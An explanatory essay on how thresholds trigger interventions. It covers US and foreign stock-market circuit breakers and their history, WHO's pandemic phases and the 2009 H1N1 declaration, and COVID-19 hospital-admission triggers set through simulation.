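The exchanges designed the first circuit breakers after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 508 points, or 22.6 percent. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the futures regulator, reports of prices and trades ran late, and by the middle of the next day sell orders had overwhelmed buyers in many shares and trading in them had stopped. The group also reports that several options and futures exchanges closed without coordinating, and that rumours spread that some clearing houses, which settle trades, were in trouble.

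A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady, an investment banker who later became Treasury secretary, concluded that a severe enough crash would stop markets with or without planned halts. It preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The SEC stressed that the halts were not meant to keep prices from reaching new levels.

The table traces the levels from there.

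| Year | Levels | Length of halt | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow, then about 12 and 19 percent | 1 hour; 2 hours | The crash of 19 October 1987 |
| 1996 | Same points, by then about 4.5 and 7 percent | 30 minutes; 1 hour | Exchanges could process large order imbalances faster |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points, about 5.4 and 8.5 percent when the exchanges proposed them | 30 minutes; 1 hour | The Dow had risen, so the old points had become ordinary falls |
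| 1998 | 10, 20 and 30 percent of the Dow, which the New York Stock Exchange converted into points every quarter | 1 hour; 2 hours; rest of the day, with shorter halts or none in the afternoon | The halts of 27 October 1997 |
| 2012 | 7, 13 and 20 percent of the S&P 500, recalculated daily | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day | The crash of 6 May 2010, which set off no halt |
| 2022 | Same levels, now permanent | Same lengths | The four halts of March 2020 |

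The early levels went out of date because a fixed number of points is a shrinking percentage of a rising index:

percentage fall needed = points ÷ index level

In 1988 the Dow stood at about 2,100, so the 250-point threshold was a fall of 12 percent. By July 1996 the Dow was at about 5,500, and 250 points was only 4.5 percent. The index had grown by roughly 13 percent a year, and at that rate a threshold fixed in points halves as a percentage of the index about every five and a half years.

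The President's Working Group had anticipated this in May 1988, when it expected quarterly reviews to keep the levels near 12 and 20 percent of the Dow. But no one was required to act on the reviews, and the exchanges kept the original point levels for more than eight years. By 1995 the SEC and the futures regulator were worried, and in 1996 they repeatedly urged the exchanges to raise the levels. The exchanges raised them in early 1997, but to well below the original percentages. The SEC accepted the new levels as an improvement, said they should go higher, and promised to work with the exchanges on a procedure for reassessing them each year.

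### 27 October 1997

The market reached the new levels before the end of the year. At 2:36 p.m. on 27 October, the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54 percent, and trading stopped for half an hour. By 3:30 the index was down 550 points. That triggered a one-hour halt with only half an hour of the trading day left, so the market closed early, with the Dow down 7.18 percent. If the levels had been the same percentages of the index as in 1988, the first halt would have required a fall of about 925 points.

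The President's Working Group concluded that neither halt was needed. The Dow had fallen at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945. Liquidity had not collapsed, brokers had enough cash, and most traders spent the half-hour halt waiting. When trading resumed, half the S&P 500 shares on the New York Stock Exchange were trading within two minutes, compared with six minutes on an ordinary morning a few days earlier. The next day the Dow fell another 2.6 percent, then rallied and closed 4.7 percent up.

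Many options and futures expire on particular Fridays and at the ends of quarters, and firms that hold them need to trade shares until the last minute to offset their risks. The 27th was not such a day, but if it had been, the early close could also have caused severe losses and added to the kind of crisis it was intended to contain.

In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages. They also stopped the 10 percent halt from applying late in the day, so that the market could usually close on time. The thresholds could still drift, because the New York Stock Exchange converted the percentages into points only once a quarter. If the Dow rose 10 percent during the quarter, a halt set at a 10 percent fall would be triggered by a 9.1 percent fall by the end.

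### 6 May 2010

The 1998 levels were too wide to catch a sudden, brief crash. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Some shares traded at one cent. The fall triggered no circuit breaker because it stopped short of 10 percent, and the rule allowed no halt at that level from 2:30 p.m. onwards anyway.

A much smaller safeguard did trigger at about 2:45, when the CME's system paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds because the price had dropped so quickly. The rebound came soon afterwards, which fits the idea that a pause gives buyers a chance to return, though one case can't establish it.

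In 2012 the SEC approved the current levels as a pilot. The exchanges replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500 and began calculating the levels every day, which ended the quarterly drift. Shorter halts allowed them to move the cut-off from 2:30 to 3:25 p.m. The SEC also approved price bands for single shares, called "limit up-limit down", which pause trading in a share if its price would otherwise move outside a band around its recent level. The bands dealt with the one-cent trades better than any market-wide halt could, because a share can collapse while the index barely moves.

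The MWCB Working Group describes the 2012 levels as, in effect, splitting the difference between the earlier ones, and concedes that setting levels with "surgical precision" is impossible. The exchanges have had only a few extreme days to learn from, and they have tended to correct for the latest one, widening the levels after a day when the market halted unnecessarily and narrowing them after a day when it didn't halt.

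### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt may also help cause the fall that triggers it. Suppose the index is down 6 percent and trading will end for the day at 7 percent. Anyone who must sell before tomorrow has a reason to sell now, and those sales push the index towards 7 percent. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, derives the effect without assuming that anyone panics. In their model, two groups of investors disagree about how well shares will do, and the optimists borrow to buy more of them. In an example with invented numbers, an optimist with $100 of her own borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. If prices fall 10 percent, her shares are worth $180 and her own stake is $80. She can sell $20 of shares, repay some of the loan, and return to holding twice her own stake. If the market closes, she can't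 do this, and a 50 percent fall before it reopens would wipe her out.

The optimists therefore cut their borrowing before the halt. As they sell, the price drops towards what the pessimists will pay. In the model, a circuit breaker lowers share prices, makes them more volatile, and raises the chance that they reach the trigger, especially once they are close. The extra volatility is greater when the pessimists have only a small share of the wealth, because the optimists then hold prices high in normal trading and prices have further to fall when the pessimists end up setting them.

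By this argument, the magnet effect should be strongest near a level that ends the trading day, because far more can go wrong for an investor during a closure that lasts until morning than during a 15-minute pause. The two halts of 27 October 1997 roughly fit that prediction.

The President's Working Group found no clear magnet effect before the 350-point halt. The Dow came within seven points of that level at 1:59 p.m., then recovered about 70 points in 11 minutes. S&P 500 shares fell about 0.03 percent a minute in the hour and a half before the halt, and 0.10 percent a minute after trading resumed, when reaching the 550-point level could have ended trading for the day. Trading also cost more because the average gap between buying and selling prices was about 50 percent wider than on a comparable day. The group thought a magnet effect had probably contributed, but it would not claim more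 from one afternoon, when prices were falling anyway and the decline didn't speed up steadily as the level came closer.

### China's four days

China's exchanges introduced their own circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached both levels. On 7 January it reached both within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

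The design closely resembled the American one that had failed in 1997. The two Chinese thresholds were 2 percentage points apart, and the American ones about 2.6. In both cases, reaching the second threshold ended trading for the day, so traders came back from the short halt knowing that a small further fall would stop them from trading until the next day.

In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC recommended moving the American 7 percent level back to 10, citing evidence that selling in China grew heavier as prices neared the 7 percent level there. China is good evidence that a badly spaced pair of levels can make a bad day worse. It is weaker evidence against circuit breakers in general, because investors had other reasons to sell, and Chinese shares kept falling later that month without the rule.

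Most other studies of the magnet effect concern price limits on single shares, which stop a share from trading beyond a set price while the rest of the market stays open. Their results conflict. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews earlier work that found a magnet effect among 439 shares in Taiwan and in the Korean market, but found prices reversing away from the limit in American Treasury bond futures. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) cites a study of the Tehran exchange in which large institutions contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors. The model's borrowers could behave that way, but so could any trader who watches the limit closely.

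Simulations have a similar difficulty. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates traders responding to a flood of mistaken sell orders. A market-wide halt and a price limit stopped the fall about equally well when they had the same width and duration. The paper warns that the results might differ if prices fell for a real reason, or if the halt depended on an index while individual shares traded freely. Both conditions were present in China and the United States.

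*Critical Market Crashes* offers an older argument against halts. In the crash of 1987, some countries with strict circuit breakers, including France, Switzerland and Israel, had among the largest total losses. The countries also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the halts, but it does count against the idea that closing a market will keep its prices up.

### The four halts of March 2020

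No market decline triggered the 2012 levels until the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States and Europe. The S&P 500 then hit the 7 percent level on four of eight trading days.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01 percent down | 7.6 percent |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58 percent down | 9.5 percent |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18 percent down | 12 percent |
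| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83 percent down | 5.2 percent |

At the SEC's request, the MWCB Working Group studied whether the rule had worked. It compared the four days with January 2020, when markets were calm, and with the rest of the volatile period from 24 February to 1 May. It looked at the size of the auctions that reopened trading, the number of shares available at the best prices, and how often individual stocks hit their own price bands afterwards. It also measured how far the midpoint between buying and selling prices moved from one second to the next.

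The exchanges promptly halted all 9,000-plus listed securities, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as a normal opening auction in January. Prices moved more from second to second than on other days, but the movements subsided after trading resumed. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without harming it.

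The SEC accepted that the halts had worked as designed and done no apparent harm, but found the evidence on whether they calmed trading inconclusive. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with what came after. American share prices also usually move most at the start of the day and settle as the morning goes on, with or without a halt. For some shares, volatility rose after trading resumed. The SEC added that circuit breakers are hard to evaluate because they are triggered rarely and only when markets are already in turmoil.

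The same objection weakens the group's case against a magnet effect. The group argued that the index had fallen well past 7 percent after each halt without reaching 13, and that on 11 March it had fallen 6.07 percent without reaching 7. This suggests that the 13 percent level exerted no strong pull, even on 16 March, when the index came within a percentage point of it. But testing for a magnet effect at 7 percent requires observing the market as it approaches that level. For three of the four halts, most of the fall came before the opening, and futures had already dropped to their own overnight limit. That leaves the halt on 18 March and the near miss on 11 March. The group, which included the exchanges that run the rule and several of the largest trading firms, was right that it had no evidence for raising the level, but it also had very little evidence against raising it.

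The group found one fault in how the futures and share markets worked together. The overnight futures limit was 5 percent, so futures stopped falling before share trading could indicate where prices were heading. The CME widened the limit to 7 percent in October 2020. It also began reopening futures five minutes before the end of a halt, to give traders a guide to prices when the share auctions began. The futures limits apply to rises too, unlike the market-wide rule for shares. On 23 November 2026, Nasdaq-100 futures briefly hit the 7 percent upper limit after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, according to CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026).

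When the SEC made the 2012 rule permanent in March 2022, it also approved a requirement for the exchanges to review the rule. After any halt, they must analyse what happened and report to the SEC within six months. They must also examine any market fall of more than 5 percent, and report if they recommend a change. These reviews, which are triggered by events, replace the quarterly reviews of 1988, which nobody had to act on. The S&P 500's fall of nearly 6 percent on 4 April 2025 was large enough to require an examination, unlike the 4.36 percent fall of 5 November 2026.

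### South Korea's repeated halts in 2026

A percentage threshold doesn't shrink relative to an index as the index grows, but choosing one still requires an assumption about how much prices usually move. In South Korea, prices started to move much more in 2026. The country's exchange halts trading for 20 minutes when an index falls at least 8 percent from the previous close and stays there for a minute, and then holds a 10-minute auction. It has further thresholds at 15 and 20 percent.

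Herald Business' *Circuit breakers triggered for second straight day* reported on 29 July 2026 that the Kospi, the main Korean index, had just set off its 15th halt since the rule began in December 1998. Nine of the 15 had come since the start of 2026, after six in the previous 27 years or so.

The halts had different causes. Exame's *Circuit breaker* (2026) links those on 4 and 9 March to the war in Iran, which also set off a halt in Thailand. Goldman and Towfighi (2026) report in *Wall Street is getting trampled by an AI sell-off* that the Kospi fell 10 percent on 23 June as investors sold technology shares. They found no obvious trigger, but noted that the index had risen 90 percent since the start of the year and that two chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, made up about half its value. At those weights, a 12 percent fall in the two companies and a 4 percent fall in everything else would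 be enough to halt the market. The American exchanges chose the S&P 500 for their circuit breakers partly because it spreads its weight across many companies and industries.

The Korean exchange also uses a milder device, the sidecar, which suspends program trading (computer-driven orders for whole baskets of shares) for five minutes when index futures move sharply. By 29 July the exchange had activated sidecars 43 times in the Kospi market that year, and in July it had done so in one market or the other on 14 of 20 trading days. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports growing doubts about whether they still work.

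The New York Stock Exchange had a similar problem in 1997. It activated a sidecar whenever S&P 500 futures fell 12 points, a threshold unchanged since 1988. This happened 37 times that year, and the orders held back were never unbalanced enough to justify halting trading in any stock. The President's Working Group thought the sidecar was probably obsolete. A trigger that fires that often is at best a nuisance, and traders may stop treating it as a warning.

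The Korean halts are not clear evidence that stopping the market restores calm. The exchange halted both the Kospi and the Kosdaq, a second index of mostly smaller companies, on 28 July, and had to halt both again the next day. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) reports that after another halt on 15 October, the Kospi finished 7.57 percent down, so it had hardly recovered from the 8 percent fall that triggered the halt. The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026) reports that the Kosdaq was up 5.27 percent the following afternoon, but it might have rebounded without a halt. The halts of 29 July and 15 October both began after noon, when shares had been trading for hours, so researchers can compare trading before and after them. The SEC could not do this for three of the four halts it studied.

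## Attaching actions to a trigger: the World Health Organization's pandemic phases

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, decided when an influenza pandemic had crossed a threshold, but governments and vaccine makers decided much of what followed, whereas American stock exchanges put the threshold and the trading halt in the same rule. WHO divided a pandemic into numbered phases by how far a new virus had spread. Many governments built their plans around those phases, and some signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared the highest one. WHO declared it on 11 June 2009, for a virus much milder than most of the plans assumed. In 2013 it reduced the number of phases and stopped linking them to what each country should do.

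### Six phases

Occasionally an influenza virus that few people are immune to passes from animals to people. If it also spreads easily between people, it can cause a pandemic. WHO published its first pandemic influenza plan in 1999, two years after the bird influenza H5N1 first infected people in Hong Kong, and revised it in 2005 and April 2009. Much of what follows comes from WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the report of an outside committee that reviewed the 2009 response. Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the committee.

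The 2009 plan kept the six phases of 2005 but changed the conditions for each.

| Phase | Condition in the 2009 plan | Main action in affected countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | An animal virus infects nobody, then a few people, then small clusters of people | Write and rehearse national plans |
| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Try to contain it at the source |
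| 5 | It causes sustained community outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region | Carry out the national plan |
| 6 | It does the same in a country of another region | Carry out the national plan |

These conditions cover only where the virus was spreading, not how ill it made people. WHO wanted the phases to depend on events health officials could observe, and it treated severity as a separate assessment to make as soon as possible. Because WHO recommended the same actions at phases 5 and 6, moving to phase 6 changed very little under its own plan, but it mattered a great deal to anyone who had written "phase 6" into a contract.

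A pandemic's spread is a poor guide to its harm. All three pandemics of the twentieth century would have reached phase 6, and in each, an infected person passed the virus on to an average of 1.3 to 1.8 others. But the 1918 virus killed 2 to 3 percent of the people who caught it, 20 to 50 million in all, while the viruses of 1957 and 1968 killed fewer than 0.2 percent, or one to four million people each.

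### What governments attached to the phases

WHO meant its plans as planning tools that each country could adapt. It reviewed 119 national plans and found that 68 percent followed the 2005 phases and only about half included the country's own triggers for action. Only 8 percent of countries had tested their plans in an exercise before 2009.

Vaccine contracts used the phases more rigidly. Manufacturers can't make a vaccine for a pandemic virus until the virus exists, and production then takes months. World capacity was far too small to supply everyone at once, so some governments signed advance-purchase agreements, which reserved a share of future production and took effect when WHO declared phase 6. Britain had such agreements with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter. A WHO declaration worked as a trigger because it was public and neither the buyer nor the seller controlled it, but it didn't measure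 how much vaccine the buyer's country would need.

Most of the plans relied on an unstated assumption that any virus that spread would also be severe, so a threshold for spread could stand in for a threshold for harm. The assumption came from H5N1, which killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. Because of H5N1, planners also thought health workers might be able to stop a pandemic early. The 2009 virus spread faster and was much less deadly than planners expected.

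### From phase 3 to phase 6 in seven weeks

The new virus, a type of H1N1 with genes from pig influenza, caused outbreaks in Mexico in early 2009. By 24 April, laboratories had found it in patients in both Mexico and California. The next day, WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, an agreement that binds 194 countries. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advised her on the declaration and on the phases.

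| Date in 2009 | WHO's decision | Known spread | Known severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Declare an emergency; stay at phase 3 | Mexico and the United States | Nearly 1,000 cases in Mexico, mostly unconfirmed, with 59 deaths |
| 27 April | Move to phase 4 | Also Canada, Spain and Britain | Too little data for a global assessment, WHO staff concluded on 28 April |
| 29 April | Move to phase 5 | 148 confirmed cases in nine countries | Severe in Mexico, mostly mild in Canada and the United States |
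| 11 June | Move to phase 6 | 26,563 confirmed cases in 73 countries by 9 June | "Moderate": most patients recovered without treatment, but a few became seriously ill |

The one action specific to phase 4 was an attempt to contain the virus at its source. Modelling studies from 2005 had suggested that antiviral drugs, quarantine and isolation might achieve this if health workers began within about three weeks. But when Chan announced phase 4, she also announced that the virus had already spread too widely to contain. WHO held three million courses of an antiviral drug for a containment operation. The manufacturer, Roche, agreed to new terms, and WHO sent the drugs to Mexico and 71 poorer countries instead. The first shipments arrived on 7 May and the last on 25 May. The planned action did not suit this virus, but the stockpile and the practised delivery system were still useful.

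The move to phase 5 was almost automatic. Chan conferred with three members of the Emergency Committee, who agreed that the virus had technically already met the condition. The Fineberg committee later criticised her for not consulting the other members.

The move to phase 6 took six weeks, even though the condition was still only a count of countries and regions. At WHO's annual assembly in May, several governments made what John Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee, called an "impassioned plea" to wait for good evidence of sustained transmission elsewhere. He said the step had "a number of ramifications" and that the committee's members wanted to be certain. Of the eight members and one adviser who later answered the Fineberg committee's questions, some thought WHO had delayed too long, and none thought it had acted too early. Attaching burdensome actions to a threshold gives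 people a reason to dispute whether it has been met, even when the condition is easy to check.

### Measures and purchases

Some governments didn't wait for WHO. Britain was already carrying out its plan on 27 April, the day it confirmed its first cases. Mexico closed schools across the country. Of 56 countries that answered a WHO survey, 34 screened arriving travellers, half advised their citizens not to visit affected countries, and six restricted imports of animals or goods. WHO had recommended against closing borders or restricting travel. One government ordered the slaughter of all the country's pigs, although the virus was spreading between people.

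Some countries acted because the global phase number had risen, before they had found a single case. Because one number applied worldwide, it couldn't be timely for every country. Countries that the virus reached early thought WHO's declarations came late, and those it reached later thought they came too soon.

Governments placed vaccine orders quickly, and the first doses arrived about five months later. France ordered 94 million doses for a population of about 64 million. Experts expected each person to need two doses, so the order would have covered 47 million people. Tests then showed that one dose was usually enough, which meant France had ordered more doses than it had people. Public concern had also faded, and fewer than one in ten French people took the vaccine. In January 2010, the government cancelled 50 million doses. Germany negotiated its order down from 50 million doses to 34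 million.

The phase 6 declaration was only part of the reason for these purchases. In May 2009, weeks before the declaration, the British government agreed to buy up to 90 million doses. No government knew how many doses people would need or how many people would want them.

Adding a severity condition to the contracts would probably not have solved the problem. The Fineberg committee found that severity remained very uncertain well after countries had to place their orders. Among 899 patients in Mexican hospitals between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. In August 2009, President Obama's science advisers described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle of that range was about five times the later estimate. A government that waited for a reliable measure of severity might have received its vaccine after the main wave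 of infections.

France and Germany had to negotiate reductions in their orders after the manufacturers had already made much of the vaccine. A better contract might have started production at phase 6 but let the buyer set the final number of doses a few months later, once it knew more about severity and dosage. Manufacturers would presumably have charged for that option. Surplus vaccine doesn't prove that a government bought badly, because the purchase was insurance against a more severe pandemic.

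### Whether WHO changed its definition

Critics accused WHO of removing severity from its definition of a pandemic so that it could declare one. Some suggested that it had done so to benefit vaccine companies. In 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians, took up the issue. A report by Paul Flynn, a British member, accused WHO of a lack of transparency and blamed it for unjustified fear and wasted public money. WHO denied that it had changed the definition to make a declaration easier or that companies had influenced its decision.

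WHO had helped create the suspicion. On the morning of 4 May 2009, one of its web pages still described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Later that day, staff removed the references to expected severity and left no note of the change. On 5 May they added that pandemics could be mild or severe. WHO also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret to protect them from outside pressure. When it published the names in August 2010, it disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. It had judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone.

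The official plans show a more gradual change.

| Plan | Place of severity |
|---|---|
| 1999 | WHO would declare a pandemic after outbreaks in several countries, with disease patterns showing that serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population |
| 2005 | One of several factors for telling phases 3, 4 and 5 apart; phase 6 required increased and sustained spread in the general population |
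| 2009 | A separate assessment that played no part in the phases |

The Fineberg committee concluded that WHO could reasonably say it hadn't changed its definition, since none of the plans explicitly made severity a requirement. That seems a generous reading of the 1999 text, which came close to requiring it. But WHO dropped that wording in 2005, and it had worked on the 2009 plan for 17 months before anyone knew of the new virus. The 1999 condition would probably not have prevented the declaration anyway, because the virus was causing serious illness and death among young people, who counted as "one segment of the population". Working-age Americans later proved to have faced 12 times the risk of death of an ordinary influenza season.

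The committee had access to WHO's internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO, or tried to. But it faulted WHO for failing to acknowledge that some criticism was legitimate, and for cutting back its press conferences after phase 6. Its most useful criticism of the phases was that they had come to serve three purposes: planning, describing the world situation, and triggering action. It recommended fewer phases, perhaps only three, and a separate measure of severity, so that the definition of a pandemic could still depend on spread alone.

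### The difficulty of measuring severity

The United States already had such a measure. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), its national public-health agency, introduced the Pandemic Severity Index, which sorted pandemics into five categories by the share of infected people who died. Category 1 covered pandemics that killed fewer than 0.1 percent, and Category 5 covered those that killed 2 percent or more. The CDC attached advice to the categories. It generally didn't recommend closing schools in Category 1, but suggested closing them for up to 12 weeks in Categories 4 and 5.

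This matched the response to the harm much better than WHO's phases did, but it relied on a number that nobody knows early in a pandemic. The first Mexican figures, 59 deaths among nearly 1,000 cases, give a death rate of about 6 percent, which is well into Category 5. Those figures missed many people with mild illness who never saw a doctor. If the true number of infections had been 100 times as large, the rate would have been 0.06 percent, or Category 1. An automatic rule would have triggered long school closures based on an undercount.

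Hospital figures are also hard to compare. Early in the outbreak, Mexico admitted every patient to slow the virus, and other countries admitted all infected pregnant women, so high admission rates there partly reflected policy. WHO had considered a global severity index in 2008 and rejected it because conditions varied so much between countries.

The CDC later replaced its index with the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework, which scores how easily a virus spreads separately from how ill it makes people. Officials start with a rough score and refine it as the data improve. WHO developed a similar tool, the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment. According to *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework*, an account of Singapore's experience, the tool's three indicators are how easily the virus spreads, how serious the illness is, and how heavily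 influenza burdens health services. *Establishing Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA) parameters and thresholds for Canada's FluWatch* reports that Canada took part in a trial from 2014 to 2016 and that WHO published official guidance in 2017.

Countries are supposed to make the assessment every week during ordinary influenza seasons, so that they have practice and a baseline when a pandemic arrives. Many had no baseline in 2009, so they couldn't tell whether their numbers were unusual. Regular assessments should help, but they can't show how many mild cases doctors have missed in the first weeks of a new virus.

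### Four phases, with no national action attached

In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It wrote that the phases would describe the global spread of a new virus, taking account of the disease it caused. Because they were an "average" across all countries, WHO said each government should act on its own assessment of risk. During the alert phase, for example, one country might be fighting an outbreak while another was still preparing.

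This fits the facts of 2009 much better. A country without cases no longer has a reason to start emergency measures just because two others have outbreaks, and a country with a severe outbreak needn't wait for the rest of the world. It also removes some of the pressure on the people who choose the phase, because less depends on their decision.

But WHO acknowledged that a pandemic declaration might still bring contracts or regulatory measures into effect. It also based the declaration on an assessment of risk, with advice from an Emergency Committee, whereas the 2009 phases had depended on the number of affected countries. This makes it harder for a company or health ministry to predict when its contract will start.

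The larger loss is that the new approach weakens commitment. Under the six phases, a health ministry could tell a reluctant finance ministry that the agreed moment to act had come. Now someone in each country has to argue for action while the evidence is still uncertain. A government can keep some of the old commitment by writing its own triggers in advance, as cities did when they tied COVID-19 restrictions to local hospital data, but WHO's guidance doesn't require this. The 2009 review gives little reason to expect that every government will do so, since only about half had chosen their own triggers even when the phases encouraged them to plan in stages.

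The start of the COVID-19 pandemic supports this worry to some extent. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments in Europe and the Americas took few strong measures until March. They might have waited under the old phases too, since WHO had designed those for influenza and governments have always been free to ignore its recommendations. The January declaration was a clear signal, but few governments had promised in advance to take specific actions in response.

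### The "pandemic emergency" of 2025

WHO's member states agreed on a higher level of alert in June 2024, when they amended the International Health Regulations. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries. The United States rejected them in July 2025, and some other governments rejected them or entered reservations. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", which is an international emergency that a communicable disease causes and that meets four further conditions:

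- the disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems to respond, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, fair and better coordinated international action across government and society.

The second and third conditions bring harm back into the definition, which addresses the main complaint of 2009. The words "high risk" let the Director-General act before the harm arrives, but they also make the declaration depend on a forecast, which requires much more judgement than Phase 6 did. In June 2009, experts could have disagreed about whether H1N1 was at high risk of overwhelming hospitals. Most health systems were coping, but some had come under strain, and nobody knew what would happen in the northern winter.

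Under the amendments, when the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, each government still decides most of its response, including whether to close schools, buy vaccine or restrict travel. WHO can issue non-binding recommendations and must help countries get access to medical products. Vaccine buyers and manufacturers could replace "phase 6" with "pandemic emergency" in their next contracts. The new trigger would take account of severity, but its declaration would be harder to predict.

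## Setting a trigger by simulation: hospital admissions during COVID-19

During COVID-19, some governments and cities set the local triggers that WHO's phases had left to them, tying limits on gatherings, shops and schools to the number of infections, hospital admissions or intensive-care patients in their area. For Austin, Texas, researchers simulated hundreds of epidemics to find the number of daily admissions at which the city should tighten its restrictions. Austin's intensive-care units stayed just within capacity in the winter of 2020–21 but overflowed the next summer, when the Delta variant arrived. Germany and the American CDC at first relied mainly on infections, but both gave more weight to hospital figures once vaccination had made infections a poor guide to severe illness.

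### Why the trigger sits far below capacity

Most of these rules aimed to keep hospitals from running out of staffed ICU beds. In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) explain that Austin tracked new admissions because they gave the clearest early warning that hospitals were about to fill up. Confirmed cases varied with the amount of testing as well as with the virus, deaths came several weeks after infection, and the number of patients in hospital depended partly on how long each one stayed.

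Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) used new ICU cases instead, because testing was most complete for the most severely ill. Their study, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, is better known as Report 9 of Imperial College London's COVID-19 team.

Even admissions are a late signal. Ferguson and colleagues assumed symptoms began about five days after infection and patients reached hospital about five days later. They expected new restrictions to take two to three weeks to show up in hospital figures. Admissions keep rising until then because the people who will need a bed in those weeks already have the virus.

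The trigger therefore needs a margin, found by division because an epidemic grows by multiplying:

trigger = capacity ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 200 ICU beds for COVID-19 patients and that each patient stays 10 days. The city can then admit 20 patients a day indefinitely. Admissions double every 7 days until 14 days after restrictions begin, then stop rising. They will double twice during that delay, so the city has to impose restrictions when admissions reach 5 a day, a quarter of what it can handle. On that day, COVID-19 patients fill only about a sixth of the 200 beds. The table shows the trigger, as a share of capacity, under other assumptions.

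| Doubling time | 14-day delay | 21-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 14 percent | 5 percent |
| 7 days | 25 percent | 13 percent |
| 11 days | 41 percent | 27 percent |
| 14 days | 50 percent | 35 percent |

The 11-day row roughly matches Austin's experience in July 2021, when average daily admissions rose from 8 to 50 in a month, according to KUT (2021). As with the flood gate, whoever sets the threshold needs to forecast how fast admissions will rise.

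*Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation* (Runge, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) used simulations to set a trigger for Chicago based on the share of ICU beds occupied. The simulated epidemics grew fairly slowly, with each infected person infecting 1.14 or 1.28 others on average. In the slower case, the city had to act by the time COVID-19 patients filled 60 percent of the beds available to them. In the faster case, it had to act by 40 percent, even with strong measures. Waiting seven more days raised the probability of running out of beds by 10 to 60 percent, and stronger measures could not make up for the delay.

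### Report 9's on-off triggers

Ferguson and colleagues simulated the people of Britain in their households, schools and workplaces. They tested a policy that would switch population-wide social distancing and school and university closures on and off over two years, until a vaccine might be available. Both measures would start when weekly new ICU cases passed an "on" trigger and stop when they fell to a quarter of it. Throughout, people with symptoms would isolate and their households would quarantine.

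The researchers tried five triggers and several values of R0, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. The table gives the results with all four measures in use.

| "On" trigger, new ICU cases a week | Peak ICU beds needed (R0 = 2.4) | Deaths in two years (R0 = 2.4) | Time under restrictions, R0 = 2.0 | R0 = 2.4 | R0 = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
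| 60 | 1,200 | 8,700 | 58 percent | 78 percent | 85 percent |
| 100 | 1,800 | 13,000 | 61 percent | 77 percent | 84 percent |
| 200 | 3,200 | 24,000 | 57 percent | 74 percent | 83 percent |
| 300 | 4,000 | 34,000 | 55 percent | 74 percent | 80 percent |
| 400 | 4,900 | 39,000 | 55 percent | 71 percent | 76 percent |

Britain could provide about 5,000 ICU beds in an emergency. In the simulation, an epidemic with an R0 of 2.4 and no control measures would have required 180,000 beds and killed 510,000 people.

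At an R0 of 2.4, raising the trigger from 60 to 400 shortened restrictions by only about seven weeks over two years and added about 30,000 deaths. The reduction was small mostly because restrictions end at a quarter of the "on" trigger, so cases have to halve twice before restrictions end and double twice before they return, whatever the trigger is. If cases take 15 days to halve under restrictions and 5 days to double without them, restrictions apply for 30 days in every 40. The small reduction at higher triggers probably comes from immunity, since more people have been infected.

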